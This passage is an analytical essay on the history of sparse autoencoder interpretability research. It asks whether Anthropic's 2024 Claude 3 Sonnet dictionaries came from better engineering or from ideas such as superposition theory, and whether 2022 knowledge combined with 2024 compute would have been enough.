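Weeks before the recruiting post, Templeton and colleagues wrote that some limitations of their work were "deeply fundamental challenges that require novel research". These limitations included features spread across layers and the lack of a way to tell whether a dictionary is good. Gao and colleagues were more hopeful about scale. They thought better techniques, more latents and more training data might make it possible to interpret the many GPT-4 activations that still had no single clear meaning.

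### The case for engineering

Anthropic used training objectives with the same minimum loss for the one-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet, but made the dictionary 256 times wider for Sonnet. The obstacles, including dead latents and the shuffling of activations, came from the increase in scale, and researchers overcame them with training fixes and software, much of it standard.

New ideas were available, and Anthropic scaled up the old one anyway. In April 2024, for example, Anthropic proposed attribution dictionary learning, which would take into account what a latent does as well as when it is active:

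Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ + α Σᵢ |zᵢ(Dᵢ · g)| + β |(x − x̂) · g|

- g is the gradient of the language model's own loss with respect to the activation vector x.
- The term with α asks that only a few latents have much effect on the language model's loss.
- The term with β penalizes reconstruction errors that matter to the language model's loss.

This would have been a real change of aim, since the ordinary loss ignores everything that happens after the activation. In a brief test on a one-layer model, the latents it produced seemed about as good as the usual ones. The researchers didn't consider the test a fair trial and put the idea off for some months. The Sonnet dictionaries used the ordinary loss.

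The timing also suggests that the main thing missing in 2022 was not an idea. Between Conjecture's report and the Sonnet dictionaries, Anthropic adopted resampling, then ghost gradients, then a recipe that needed neither, but no new principle.

The method must have been well chosen, because it still worked with the same objective after a 256-fold increase in scale. That important choice was made before the last eighteen months, so someone who looks only at that period may see only engineering.

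### The case for ideas

Researchers used the theory of superposition to decide what to build. Without it, they would have had no obvious reason to describe a vector of a few thousand numbers with a list of millions. An SAE that wide would have seemed to have far too many parameters, and splitting one concept among several latents would have seemed like a fault to train away. The theory also explained why sparsity should make it possible to recover the features. Toy models were the only cases where researchers could compare an SAE's answer with the truth, which Bricken and colleagues called crucial to their early progress.

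Convergence between groups is evidence that the theory had this effect. In September and October 2023, Cunningham and colleagues, Bricken and colleagues, and a group led by Alex Tamkin all reported finding interpretable features in transformers using some form of dictionary learning. Tamkin's group used a variant in which each feature is either on or off. Bricken and colleagues say the toy models motivated Cunningham's project. The older mathematics had been available for decades without leading to a similar burst of work on transformers.

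Knowing what to give up also helped. In 2022 Anthropic had designed SoLU, an activation function that encourages features to line up with neurons. It made more neurons interpretable, but apparently made others even less so. The failed attempts at sparse models, and the small example that explained them, ended that line of work. Otherwise, a team with a large budget might have spent it on training new language models that performed worse and were still hard to interpret. An SAE doesn't change the language model, so Anthropic could study one that was already in commercial use.

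The theory could be useful without being right in every detail. In the theory, features were directions that push one another apart and end up fairly evenly spaced. But the one-layer dictionaries contained dense clusters of related directions, and Bricken and colleagues concluded that their earlier picture had missed "something crucial". Tom Henighan, who led Anthropic's dictionary learning project, compared superposition to caloric, the weightless fluid that scientists once thought heat consisted of. No such fluid exists, but Sadi Carnot used the theory to work out principles of heat engines that engineers still rely on. Henighan argued in Anthropic's April 2024 update that superposition could likewise guide useful work even if someone later disproves it.

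The remaining faults are also evidence that ideas mattered. However much compute is used, an L1 penalty makes latents activate too weakly, and Templeton and colleagues believed that this did significant harm. Fixing this weakness required new sparsity rules. Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues later built techniques from Rajamanoharan and colleagues into Anthropic's training setup. Better training would not remove feature absorption either, since absorption lowers the loss.

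That last argument shows that further progress needs ideas, but it is weak evidence about what produced the progress up to 2024. The arguments about what to look for and which approaches to abandon bear more directly on that period.

### Would 2022 knowledge and 2024 compute have been enough?

Suppose a team at the end of 2022 had the computing budget of 2024 and a model as capable as Claude 3 Sonnet. It would have had the theory of superposition, Conjecture's plain SAE and the k-sparse autoencoder. It would also have had most of the infrastructure in principle, because tensor sharding, gradient clipping and scaling laws for language models already existed. It would have lacked the remedies for dead latents, the later initialization methods and any experience of what a good SAE run looks like.

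The direct evidence suggests that a large budget alone would not have been enough in 2022. The 2023 setup often failed at large widths even with resampling, which a team in 2022 would not have had. Conjecture also probably stopped training its SAEs on a real language model too early, and none of the signs it was watching made this clear. Without clearer signs, a team could have spent a very large budget on a bad run and learned little from it.

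Still, a run that wasted most of its latents might have found a lot. If 90% of 34 million latents had died, as in OpenAI's worst case without remedies, 3.4 million would have survived, more than the 2.7 million living latents in the middle of the three Sonnet dictionaries. If those survivors behaved like Sonnet's, they would have covered concepts that appear as rarely as once in about 3.4 million tokens, compared with once in 11.7 million for the largest dictionary. Several of the best-known examples, including the latents for code errors and inner conflict, came from the smallest dictionary, which had only about a million living latents. This estimate is optimistic, because the death rate might have been even higher at that width and many of the survivors might have been near-copies of one another.

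Small teams also found the missing fixes fairly quickly, in about a year and a half. Even in April 2024, Anthropic estimated that the whole field of mechanistic interpretability had perhaps 50 full-time positions, 17 of them its own. A team with plenty of compute could have run thousands of small trials and might have found resampling or something like it within months. So such a team would most likely still have built a dictionary with a million or so useful latents, but later and at great expense. It probably couldn't have built the largest dictionaries of 2024 until somebody had worked out how to keep their latents from dying.

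A team with the training fixes of 2024, but only the hour on a single GPU that Cunningham and colleagues used for each SAE, would have got a clean but small dictionary. It would have had no latents for rare concepts, since an SAE can't represent more concepts separately than it has latents, however well it is trained. A team with the compute and fixes of 2024 but no theory of superposition might have followed Yun and colleagues and learned at most one direction per dimension, which would be some thousands for a large model. It could have found by trial that wider dictionaries reconstruct better. But wider dictionaries also reconstruct random noise better, so the team could not have concluded from the falling error that there were millions of concepts to find.
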